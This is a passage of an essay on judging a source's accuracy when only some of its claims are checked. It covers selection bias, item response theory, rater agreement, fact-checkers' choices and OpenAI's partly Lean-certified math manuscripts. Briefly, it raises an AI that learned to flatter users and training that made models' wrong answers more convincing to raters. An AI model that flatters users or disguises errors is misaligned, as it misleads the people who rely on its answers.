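The table allows a small test of applying a checked group's accuracy to an unchecked group within the same domain. Someone who had checked BoolQ and used that rate for RACE-H would have been 2 to 7 points too high for three of the models and 36 points too high for GPT-4o. The researchers call this a clear weakness of GPT-4o. The accuracies don't show whether it misunderstood the passages or failed for a more mundane reason, such as the format of its answers.

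With two benchmarks per domain, the data hardly constrain the concentration, so the prior has a large influence. The researchers therefore let an assessor state ranges for the prior and report the range of conclusions that follow. In their illustration, an assessor expects 80% to 90% accuracy in reasoning (*m*), with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations (*k*). With *m* = 0.85 and *k* = 30, GPT-4o's RACE-H result would be more than four standard deviations below the mean. An assessor who chose those values would soon discover the error from RACE-H results, but could not discover a similar error in a domain that nobody could check.

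The model calculates a user's overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy in each domain by how often the user asks about it. Using the simple averages in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be right 51% of the time for someone whose questions are 90% coding and 83% for someone whose questions are 90% reading. The researchers had no usage data, so they used benchmark sizes as weights, which they warn is unsuitable for real deployments.

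Claims can also belong to several groups at once. *DEPART* (2026) models accuracy by language, benchmark and language model. It separates variation due to the language itself from variation specific to that language's combination with a particular model or benchmark. Many combinations of language and benchmark have only one observation, so the estimates rely heavily on pooling.

### Ability and difficulty

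Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, gives each question its own difficulty. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a source with ability *a* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *P*, where

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b*.

A common extension multiplies *a* − *b* by a number for each item, called its discrimination, so that some items separate strong sources from weak ones more sharply than others. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies models of this kind to language models that grade students' answers. Each answer is an item, and its difficulty is how hard it is to grade correctly.

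The Rasch model helps in judging a source because difficulty estimated from one source's record can be applied to another. The source with the record of 300 checks was right on 95% of routine claims and 60% of hard ones, so the hard claims are about 2.5 units more difficult. If a second source gets 80% of the same routine claims right and nobody has checked its hard claims, the model predicts that it will get only 24% of the hard ones right.

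The prediction requires the same claims to be hard for every source, which is not the case on the four benchmarks. GPT-4o did much worse than the other models on RACE-H. If that gap reflected lower general ability, the Rasch model would predict about 66% accuracy for it on BoolQ. GPT-4o got 91%, the highest of the four models.

Researchers also need many sources to measure difficulty well. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tens or hundreds of language models can give much less precise item estimates than the large samples of people who take exams. It recovers some information by using the probability a model assigned to the correct option, where that is available, as well as whether the model chose it. This still requires someone to know the correct option. If a claim can't be checked, no source's answer can be marked right or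 wrong, so the user has to guess the claim's difficulty from features such as its subject or length.

### Accuracy from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates when the right answers are unknown. It applies when several raters judge the same cases, as when doctors assess the same patients. Dawid and Skene assumed that each rater has their own error rates and that, given the truth about a case, raters err independently. The method starts from a guess at the true answers, for example by majority vote. It estimates each rater's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess by giving more accurate raters more weight, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

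It seems odd that this could work without an answer key, but a simple case shows how. Suppose sources answer yes-or-no questions and each is equally accurate on the true yeses and the true noes. If two of them have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and agree on a share *g* of the questions, then

2*g* − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

Three sources give three such equations in three unknowns. If they agree pairwise on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, and each does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

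The method therefore works on claims that can't be checked, but it assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the same three sources share a misconception and give the same false answer to a fifth of the questions, while behaving as before on the rest. Their true accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%, but because they now agree more often, the equations give estimates of 91%, 85% and 78%. Language models trained on much the same text could easily fail in this way.

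*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) distinguishes how often an AI system agrees with human readers, which researchers can count, from an unobserved reference standard, which methods like Dawid and Skene's try to estimate.

### Reliability inferred from content

Listeners often have neither a record nor a second source. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model for this situation in 2003, in which the claim itself is evidence about the person who makes it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, describe it as a reasonable strategy where people lack a source's forecasting history. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. If the listener gives the claim a probability *h* and the source a probability *ρ*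 of being reliable, then after hearing the claim he should put the source's reliability at

*ρh* / (*ρh* + (1 − *ρ*)/2).

When *ρ* = 0.5 and the source asserts something the listener thought 90% probable, its probability of being reliable rises to 64%. If the listener thought the claim only 30% probable, the source's probability of being reliable falls to 37.5%, though the claim's own probability rises to 56%. If a second, independent source asserts the same unlikely claim, the first source's probability of being reliable recovers to 53%, and a third source raises it to 61%. Madsen and colleagues found this fall and recovery in people's judgements too. Participants lowered their ratings again when they learned that the sources shared a background, such as a poor school, which made their agreement weaker evidence.

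Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, report that people spontaneously use a claim's expectedness to judge its source. They compared the coin-flipping model with one by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can also be anti-reliable, so its claims are evidence for the opposite. In a 2015 conference paper of the same name, 91 people rated claims from 0 to 10 before and after hearing who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and its source was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.9 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. The coin-flipping model doesn't allow for that drop.

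These experiments show how people revise their trust, but they don't show that the revised trust is accurate. The rule raises trust in a source that agrees with the listener and lowers it in one that disagrees, even when the listener is wrong. Suppose the listener gives ten unrelated claims an 80% probability each, and a source asserts all ten. Each assertion multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 1.6, so a source that began at 50% ends at 99%, though no one has checked any of the claims.

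The model goes wrong partly because it compares an honest expert only with a coin-flipper and leaves out the flatterer, who asserts whatever the listener already believes. By the listener's own probabilities, an honest expert would agree with him on all ten claims only 11% of the time, while a flatterer always would. If he initially considers all three equally likely, the ten agreements lower the probability that the source is an honest expert from 33% to about 10%. He has good reason to include the flatterer when the source is an AI system that may have learned in training to please its users.

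## How claims come to be checked

Sorting a source's claims by domain or difficulty helps only if the checked claims in each group resemble the unchecked ones, which depends on how people chose what to check. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. The record of 300 checks can be laid out as a spreadsheet with 1,000 rows, one for each claim. Its columns show whether the claim is routine or hard, whether anyone checked it, and whether it is right. The last column is blank for the 700 unchecked claims.

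Whether a user can fill in those blanks from the completed rows depends on the checking mechanism, the process that determines which of a source's claims people check.

### A lottery, a quota and a hunch

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that left some values blank. Statisticians now sort such processes into three types, and each corresponds to a simple rule for choosing which claims to check.

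The first is a lottery, like the earlier draw of 300 claims from a hat. Every claim has a 30% chance of being checked, regardless of its kind or whether it is right, so the verdicts on unchecked claims are missing completely at random.

A checker with a quota might instead decide to draw 280 of the routine claims and 20 of the hard ones. A routine claim now has a 47% chance of a check and a hard claim only 5%. But two hard claims still have the same chance, even if one is right and the other wrong. The blanks are "missing at random", a confusing name, since the chances are no longer equal for all claims. It means that once the recorded features are known, being right makes no further difference. With *Y* = 1 for a right claim, *C* = 1 for a checked one and *X* for the recorded features,

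P(*C* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*C* = 1 | *X*).

By Bayes' theorem, it follows that

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *C* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *C* = 0).

So within each kind of claim, the accuracy on checked claims carries over to unchecked ones. This works only for kinds that had some chance of being checked, a condition called positivity. If the quota for hard claims had been zero, none would have been checked, and the record would give no estimate of their accuracy.

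Most checkers don't choose claims at random or by quota. They follow up a claim because it sounds wrong or because the evidence is close to hand. Even before they know whether the claim is right, what caught their attention may be related to the answer. Two hard claims that look identical in the spreadsheet then have different chances of being checked, and the more suspicious one is also more likely to be wrong. The missing verdicts are therefore missing not at random. The press office that published only the claims it had found right is an extreme case.

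The type of missingness depends on both how the checker chooses claims and what he records. Suppose he gives every claim a suspicion score and chooses by lottery among claims with the same score. The verdicts on unchecked claims are then missing at random given the score if he keeps the scores, but missing not at random if he discards them.

### The covariance of being right and being checked

A short identity gives the size of the error. Let π be the share of claims that people checked. The product *YC* equals 1 only for a claim that is both right and checked, so its average over all the claims is π times the accuracy among the checked ones. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and therefore

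cov(*Y*, *C*) = π × (accuracy among checked claims) − π × (accuracy among all claims).

Dividing by π gives

accuracy among checked claims − accuracy among all claims = cov(*Y*, *C*) / π.

The identity holds exactly for any list of claims, however people chose which ones to check. The gap is zero if people check right and wrong claims at the same rate. If they check right claims at a higher rate, the record makes the source look more accurate than it is.

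In the running example, if the checker used the quota and the accuracies he found also hold for the unchecked claims, then 95% of the 320 unchecked routine claims are right (304), as are 60% of the 380 unchecked hard claims (228). That makes 532 of the 700 unchecked claims, or 76%. Adding the 278 right claims in the record gives 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. The checked accuracy of 92.7% is therefore 11.7 points too high as an estimate for all the claims. The covariance between being checked and being right is 0.278 − 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.035, and dividing it by 0.3, the share of claims checked, also gives 11.7 points.

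Because the identity does not include the number of claims, the gap would still be 11.7 points if the source had made 10,000 claims and people had checked 3,000 in the same proportions. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng made this argument about large surveys in 2018. By his reasoning, the error from these 300 checks is about as large as the typical error from a random sample of only 11 claims.

### Three explanations for one record

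The 76% depends on the checker having picked hard claims without regard to whether they were right. If he tended to pick hard claims that were easy to confirm, and only 40% of the hard claims he skipped are right, the number of right claims among the 700 falls from 532 to 456, or 65%. If he tended to pick hard claims that looked suspicious, 76% is too low. All three rows below assume that he picked routine claims at random.

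| How he chose among hard claims | Right hard claims he checked | Wrong hard claims he checked | Accuracy on unchecked hard claims | Accuracy on all 700 unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 of 240 (5.0%) | 8 of 160 (5.0%) | 60% | 76% |
| Favouring easy confirmations | 12 of 164 (7.3%) | 8 of 236 (3.4%) | 40% | 65% |
| Favouring suspicious claims | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 76% | 85% |

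If the checker is about twice as likely to check right claims as wrong ones, or the reverse, but only among the hard claims, the answer can be as low as 65% or as high as 85%. He might not notice that he has such a preference. In the second row, he checks about one in 14 of the right hard claims and one in 30 of the wrong ones.

In every row he checked 20 hard claims and found 12 right, so nobody can tell the three cases apart by analyzing the 300 results. A user has to know something about how the checker chooses claims, or get further checks that follow a known rule. In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias, and it arises when doctors give a definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

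### Fact-checkers

Political fact-checkers publish their selection rules, and several say they look for doubtful claims. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) compares these rules. PolitiFact, an American site, looks for statements that are verifiable, significant and possibly misleading. Snopes follows its readers' interests, which it gauges from their searches and questions. Full Fact, in Britain, covers topics of national interest for which reference sources exist and its staff have the expertise. Full Fact comes closest to choosing on recorded features alone, though it doesn't explain how it picks claims within a topic.

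FactCheck.org filters its claims twice. Its staff first pick out statements that look doubtful, then ask the speaker for evidence and leave the claim out if the evidence is good. Politicians therefore get no credit in the published record for surprising statements they can back up.

Such rules produce records in which few claims are correct. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2021. Of the claims PolitiFact selected in 2021, fewer than 10% were correct, counting the verdicts "true" and "mostly true" as correct and "half true" as mixed.

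The people PolitiFact covers may be right more often than the claims on its list, of which 10% are right. If 80% of their checkable claims were right, PolitiFact would produce that list by being 36 times as likely to select a wrong claim as a right one. If 50% were right, it would need to be only nine times as likely. Readers cannot tell from the list which ratio applies.

A ratio of 36 is more plausible than it sounds, because fact-checkers select so few claims. In one dataset of American debates and speeches that Allein and Moens describe, FactCheck.org analysed claims in 282 of 8,946 sentences, about 3%. Many of the other sentences made no factual claim, but the site still had plenty of claims to choose from. When only 3% are selected, a covariance of just −0.02 produces a gap of more than 60 points.

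The share of claims that PolitiFact rated false grew after 2016. Glockner and colleagues say that fact-checkers increasingly selected false claims. The speakers may also have become less accurate, or PolitiFact may have turned from speeches to viral posts. The verdicts alone are consistent with all three explanations.

Fact-checkers also disagree about what to check. In a dataset from the 2016 presidential campaign, only one of 880 sentences was on the lists of all nine organisations that the compilers consulted. Twelve of the sentences were on seven lists, and 97 were on four. A politician's accuracy on checked claims can therefore depend on whose list a reader uses, even if the organisations would agree on whether each sentence was true.

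Shao, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, drew 50 articles at random from websites that journalists and fact-checkers had flagged as sources of misinformation. Six made no factual claim, and reviewers could verify 27% of the others. So a random sample of articles from notoriously unreliable websites scored better than the claims PolitiFact selected from public debate in general. The comparison is rough, since one study judged articles and the other single claims, in different years and by different standards. It would still make little sense to conclude from it that the flagged websites are more trustworthy than the average politician.

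Shao and colleagues also found that the share of articles they could verify fell by half when they sampled articles in proportion to how often people had tweeted them. Sampling equally from all the articles estimates the accuracy of what the sites publish, while weighting by tweets comes closer to estimating the accuracy of what people see.

### Claims that automated checks leave out

When the reviewers could not verify an article, they counted it as misinformation. This lowers the measured accuracy if some of those articles were true, but leaving them out would have raised it if many were false. Anyone who automates checking faces the same decision, far more often, about claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

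Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers refuted 75 false or misleading claims. For 20 of them, the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim, such as official statistics. For 49, they relied on knowing where the claim came from. One claim was that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No article contradicted this, so the fact-checkers refuted it by showing that it rested on a false assumption about the vaccines' ingredients. Most automated systems look only for contradicting evidence, so at best they could refute about a quarter of these claims, and their record would leave out false claims that have no direct evidence against them.

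Researchers who measure the factual accuracy of language models have handled unsettled claims in several ways. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a generated biography into short statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected in 2024 that much of what models write can't be proven true or false. Their metric, VeriScore, discards opinions, advice and hypotheticals, then searches the web for support for the remaining statements. VeriFastScore (2025) trains one model to do both steps at once, which is faster but leaves out the same material. FactBench (2024) instead labels statements that web evidence doesn't settle "undecidable".

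How unsettled statements are counted can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of model. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, and a search supports 12, contradicts 3 and doesn't settle the other 5. Dropping the five gives an accuracy of 80%, and counting them as wrong gives 60%. If the search was right about the other 15, the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. Discarding a whole type of statement also violates positivity. If a user asks about a drug, VeriScore would check the statement that the drug contains codeine but not the advice to take two tablets at night. The user may well act on that advice, and a high score on the other statements is no evidence that it is sound.

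Selection can also enter when researchers correct their own scoring. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave 150 mathematics problems to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with the same limit on answer length. An automatic rule marked 82.9% of the Qwen answers and 75.0% of the DeepSeek answers correct. Such rules sometimes reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so Yang and Hou sent suspected cases to a panel of three other language models. The panel received 70 of the 75 rejected DeepSeek answers but only 24 of the 77 rejected Qwen answers. After Yang and Hou changed the score to correct for every answer that all three panel models accepted, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points instead of trailing by 7.9.

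Yang and Hou warn that the reversal reflects their selection of cases as well as the scoring. The unequal coverage probably explains little of it, because 49 of the 53 Qwen answers that the panel never saw had run out of space before reaching a final answer. The restriction to rejected answers is a more serious concern, because reviewing only those can raise a model's measured accuracy but never lower it. The result therefore depends on the automatic rule having accepted very few wrong answers.

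### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by a model it had not released. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also sharing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an outside analysis, puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, which would be about 156 of the 372 results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative gave the website Retraction Watch a slightly different figure, saying that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

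A wrong proof can't get a certificate. If someone tries to put one into Lean, the attempt fails, and the result stays among the uncertified ones. The 156 machine-checked results are therefore a list of successes with no list of failures, much like the press office's report, rather than a large sample with a perfect score. What they imply about the rest depends on how many of the right proofs got a certificate.

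| Share of right proofs with a certificate | Accuracy on all 372 results | Accuracy on the uncertified results |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 84% | 72% |
| 60% | 70% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% | 31% |

The top of the table is the better guide if OpenAI certified correct proofs as fast as it could and has not finished, while the bottom is better if it tried to certify everything and failed mostly where the proofs were wrong. A count of failed attempts, with the reason for each, would help show which happened, but in its announcement OpenAI promised only to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

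A proof can lack a certificate for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematics benchmarks, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem. Lean's library did not contain the theorem, so the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. Certification is therefore harder in fields whose basic results nobody has yet put into Lean. If only the field affected whether a proof was certified, certificates would be missing at random given the field, and a field with few certificates might be no less accurate than one with many.

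Some evidence suggests that certification varies by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), relaying an interview with New Scientist, reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant and found one with a Lean proof. It isn't clear whether he meant one of the 30 or one of the seven. One in 30 would be far below 42%, but if the true rate were 42%, a sample of seven would still contain one or none about 13% of the time.

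#### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in two others that built on it. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

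Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has published how many of the manuscripts were read closely enough to find such an error. The result would be excellent if reviewers had examined all 722 but poor if they had examined 30. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they are closer to one failure than three. Another such mistake could have larger consequences. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

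Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority. This seems sensible, though it rests on his judgement of the work rather than on a sample of it.

#### Whether a certificate covers the claim

A Lean certificate establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the one in the manuscript. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small for some results, such as one about the Riemann zeta function. Its formal version is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and outsiders have replicated the check.

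A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's proof is correct, and readers may have taken a check of one claim as a check of another.

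#### Before and after publication

OpenAI selected the results before anyone outside the company saw them. It posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. It would also matter whether the model gave up on those problems or offered bad proofs, which are false claims. Someone who gives the model a new problem needs to know how often it offers a bad proof.

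An earlier release is a poor guide to the October results for a similar reason. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. Most of the results published in October have no such certificate, so they are not exchangeable with the earlier ten. After ten successes out of ten, the prediction rule with a uniform prior gives the next result a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of being right, but that estimate assumes exchangeability and so does not apply to the October results.

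Human readers now choose which uncertified proofs to examine, and they don't choose at random. Some manuscripts are too unclear to get a careful reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. If unclear proofs are also more likely to be wrong, the error rate that readers find in the clear ones will understate the rate in the rest.

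Well-known problems attract readers, but proofs about them aren't always checked quickly. The October release includes a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in geometry. The proof was still unverified in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose own work the result simplifies, said he didn't know whether anyone understood it. The same outlet reports that an Anthropic mathematician used the company's Claude model to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that researchers verified it within about a week of its announcement. A tally that week of verified AI proofs would have included the Riemann proof and left out the Hodge proof, whether or not the Hodge proof is correct.

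## Why difficulty differs between checked and unchecked claims

A right answer can be hard to find but easy to check, or the reverse. Mathematicians had failed for decades to prove either the Riemann hypothesis or the special case of the Hodge conjecture, but of the two AI-written proofs, only the Riemann one was reportedly quick to check. People choose which claims to check mostly by how hard they are to check, but the source's accuracy depends on how hard the question is to answer. If these two difficulties are related, the checked claims will be easier or harder to get right than the rest.

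### Answering and checking

A claim can be hard to answer, hard to check, both or neither. It is hard to answer when the source often gets claims like it wrong, the kind of difficulty item response theory measures. It is hard to check when the people relying on the source would need a lot of time, money or knowledge to find out whether it is right.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
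| Easy to answer | A shop assistant adds up a bill | The only witness says which hand the robber used |
| Hard to answer | A solver fills in a difficult Sudoku | An economist predicts how a new tax will affect wages over 30 years |

A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. A witness can learn what happened just by seeing it, but the jury can't go back and watch the event to check the testimony.

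Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims. Half are easy to answer, and it gets 95% of those right. The other half are hard, and it gets 60% right. Half of the 1,000 claims are easy to check, and people check 50% of those and 10% of the rest. Among claims that are equally hard to answer, the source is just as accurate on those that are easy to check as on those that aren't.

| Which claims are easy to check | Hard-to-answer claims among the 300 checked | Accuracy on checked claims | Accuracy on unchecked claims |
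|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the easy-to-answer ones (400 of 500) | 90 | 84.5% | 74.5% |
| An even mixture | 150 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Mostly the hard-to-answer ones (400 of 500) | 210 | 70.5% | 80.5% |

The source and the checkers behave the same way in every row. Preferring claims that are easy to check overstates the source's accuracy in the top row, introduces no bias in the middle row, and understates the source's accuracy in the bottom row.

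### Recall and Sudoku

Checking the year of a treaty requires knowing it or looking it up, and so does giving the year in the first place. For facts like this, answers that are hard to check also tend to be hard to produce. A completed Sudoku is different because checking it requires only the rules, even if solving it was hard.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how closely the two go together for language models. They ran 37 models on nine sets of problems. Three of the sets, with 1,000 problems each, were Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, small logic puzzles, and multiplications of 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers). The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, social science and natural science. Models then acted as checkers, each reading a problem and an answer, reasoning about them and judging whether the answer was correct.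 The main results on checking come from the 21 models that developers had trained beyond the first stage of predicting text.

Across the nine sets, the models' accuracy at solving correlated strongly with their accuracy at checking. This held whether they checked their own answers, those of models in the same family or those of unrelated models.

Part of that correlation is automatic. A checker that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the solver, so it scores 90% on an easy set and 30% on a hard one. Lu and colleagues therefore also calculated what they call verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, which is zero for a checker that accepts everything. If a solver gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 72 of those and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, then 72 of the 78 accepted answers are right, which is 92%, a gain of 12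 points.

When models checked other models' answers, gains were higher on sets that the models found easier to solve, but when a model checked its own answers, the gain had essentially no relation to how easy the set was. I take this as moderate evidence that easier questions are easier to check. However, there were only nine sets, and a pattern across subjects may not hold within a single subject, where a user chooses between two tax questions, for example.

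Sudoku, the logic puzzles and both kinds of mathematics were easier to check than their solving difficulty would suggest, and gave larger gains. Checking answers to the science and common-sense questions took essentially the same knowledge as answering them. The product of large matrices can be checked with a shortcut, by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and comparing the results. Lu and colleagues grouped matrix multiplication with the science and common-sense questions because they considered it to have no shortcut for checking. How hard a claim is to check therefore depends partly on which methods the checker knows.

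AI models can also be worse at checking solutions than at producing them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that this is often the case in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. Lu and colleagues found that a checker accepts more wrong answers when its own solutions are more similar to the solver's. A user who has one model check another from the same family is therefore likely to get too favourable a record, because the check is only partly independent of the source.

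### Samples that are too easy or too hard

A checked sample will be too easy if checkers prefer claims they can settle with little effort and the obstacles to settling a claim also make the source more likely to get it wrong. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes such obstacles in claims that PolitiFact had checked. A simple search was enough to settle a claim about abolishing the U.S. immigration enforcement agency, but PolitiFact consulted historians about a claim that over 300,000 slaveholders had fought in the Union army.

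Some claims were too vague to look up, and others required a checker to combine several documents. Often the evidence existed but was hard to reach. On average, Bing's first 50 results included fewer than 10% of the websites that PolitiFact cited, and about 41% of a sample of PolitiFact's sources were in a form that a program would struggle to read, such as tables or pages behind a paywall. An AI system that answers by searching the web faces the same obstacles as a checker who does the same, so its errors would be concentrated among the claims the checker gives up on.

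Singh and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers could prioritize claims that are easy or fast to check. This would let a small staff cover more claims but would also make the checked claims less like the unchecked ones.

Test builders often select questions that models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions published in 2025, the builders tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* describes a milder filter, which collects the questions that at least two of the top models missed. Such filters keep a test useful for comparing strong models, but a low score on it is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary questions.

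Suppose a model reliably answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on the other 200, getting half right. Its accuracy is 90%. If a test builder keeps only the 100 questions the model missed, the model's initial score on that test is zero. If it guesses again on those 100, it will get about 50 right without having improved, because a single unlucky guess was enough to put a question on the test. A different model that guesses on different questions might score even higher.

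The filter also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If the builder wrote down a wrong answer for 10 of the 1,000 questions, a model that answers those ten correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps all ten. Questions with a wrong key rise from 1% of the original set to about 9% of the filtered set.

The bias can therefore be in either direction, as it can with fact-checkers who look for doubtful statements. Before correcting a record for it, a user needs to know whether the people who built the record were trying to save effort or to find the source's mistakes.

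### Questions that people find easy

If AI systems found the same things hard as people do, a user who suspected that the checked claims were easier than the rest could correct for it. He could sort all the claims by how hard they look to him and compare checked claims with unchecked ones that look equally hard.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing jobs such as rearranging an agenda. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of the time they expected an average person to fail it.

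On average, the models' accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, and the correlations were high for nearly every task and model family. But the models also got easy questions wrong. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that puzzle users because they can add 50-digit numbers but then fail at 3,913 plus 92. A user who has seen the model get the long sums right would not think to check the short one.

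Those models are several generations old, so their particular failures tell us little about current systems. The mismatch also appears in the German medical exams. Across more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams, the correlations between how hard a question was for students and how hard it was for AI models were 0.32 and 0.33. Random variation in the models' answers would lower these figures, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Even so, grouping the questions by how hard students found them would put together many that are not equally hard for a model.

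Zhou and colleagues also found that the early models often failed to answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. On difficult questions, the people checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in newer models by measuring how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's explanation. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater who accepts everything gets 50% however accurate the model is. It also gives equal weight to answers that raters could judge correctly without the explanation and answers that they could not.

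The most accurate of the seven models compared tended to have some of the lowest scores, and the loss was concentrated on wrong answers. Training can produce the same effect within a single model. One small model's explanations helped raters catch 72% of the arithmetic errors they had missed when they saw only the answer, but 60% after the model was trained on examples of preferred answers. All of these raters were language models. In a smaller test, 19 students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one. The difference is very small, but it suggests that the explanations weren't helping.

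A user who checks answers by reading the explanations will count some wrong answers as right, so the record will overstate the source's accuracy even on the claims he checked. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, report that people's belief that AI solutions were correct exceeded the solutions' accuracy by up to 80.8 percentage points, and that people were less able to check solutions as problems became more complex. They surveyed only 23 volunteers from one German campus, so I would put little weight on the size of the gap.

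People also have their own ideas about which questions resemble one another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's performance on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks, and people generalised consistently enough for a program to predict their conclusions. Yet when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

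In a made-up example, a weak model can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions. Its user has a fair idea which ones, so he gives it 40 and gets 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones. A stronger model can correctly answer 80. Its user is so impressed that he gives it all 100 and gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the stronger model is better, with a net score of 60 against 36. If a wrong answer does ten times that much harm, the weak model scores 18 and the stronger one scores −120.

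Vafa and colleagues worked with models that newer ones have since surpassed. Higher accuracy reduces the damage because fewer errors remain to surprise people, but it doesn't make people better at guessing where those errors are.

### Code that passes its tests

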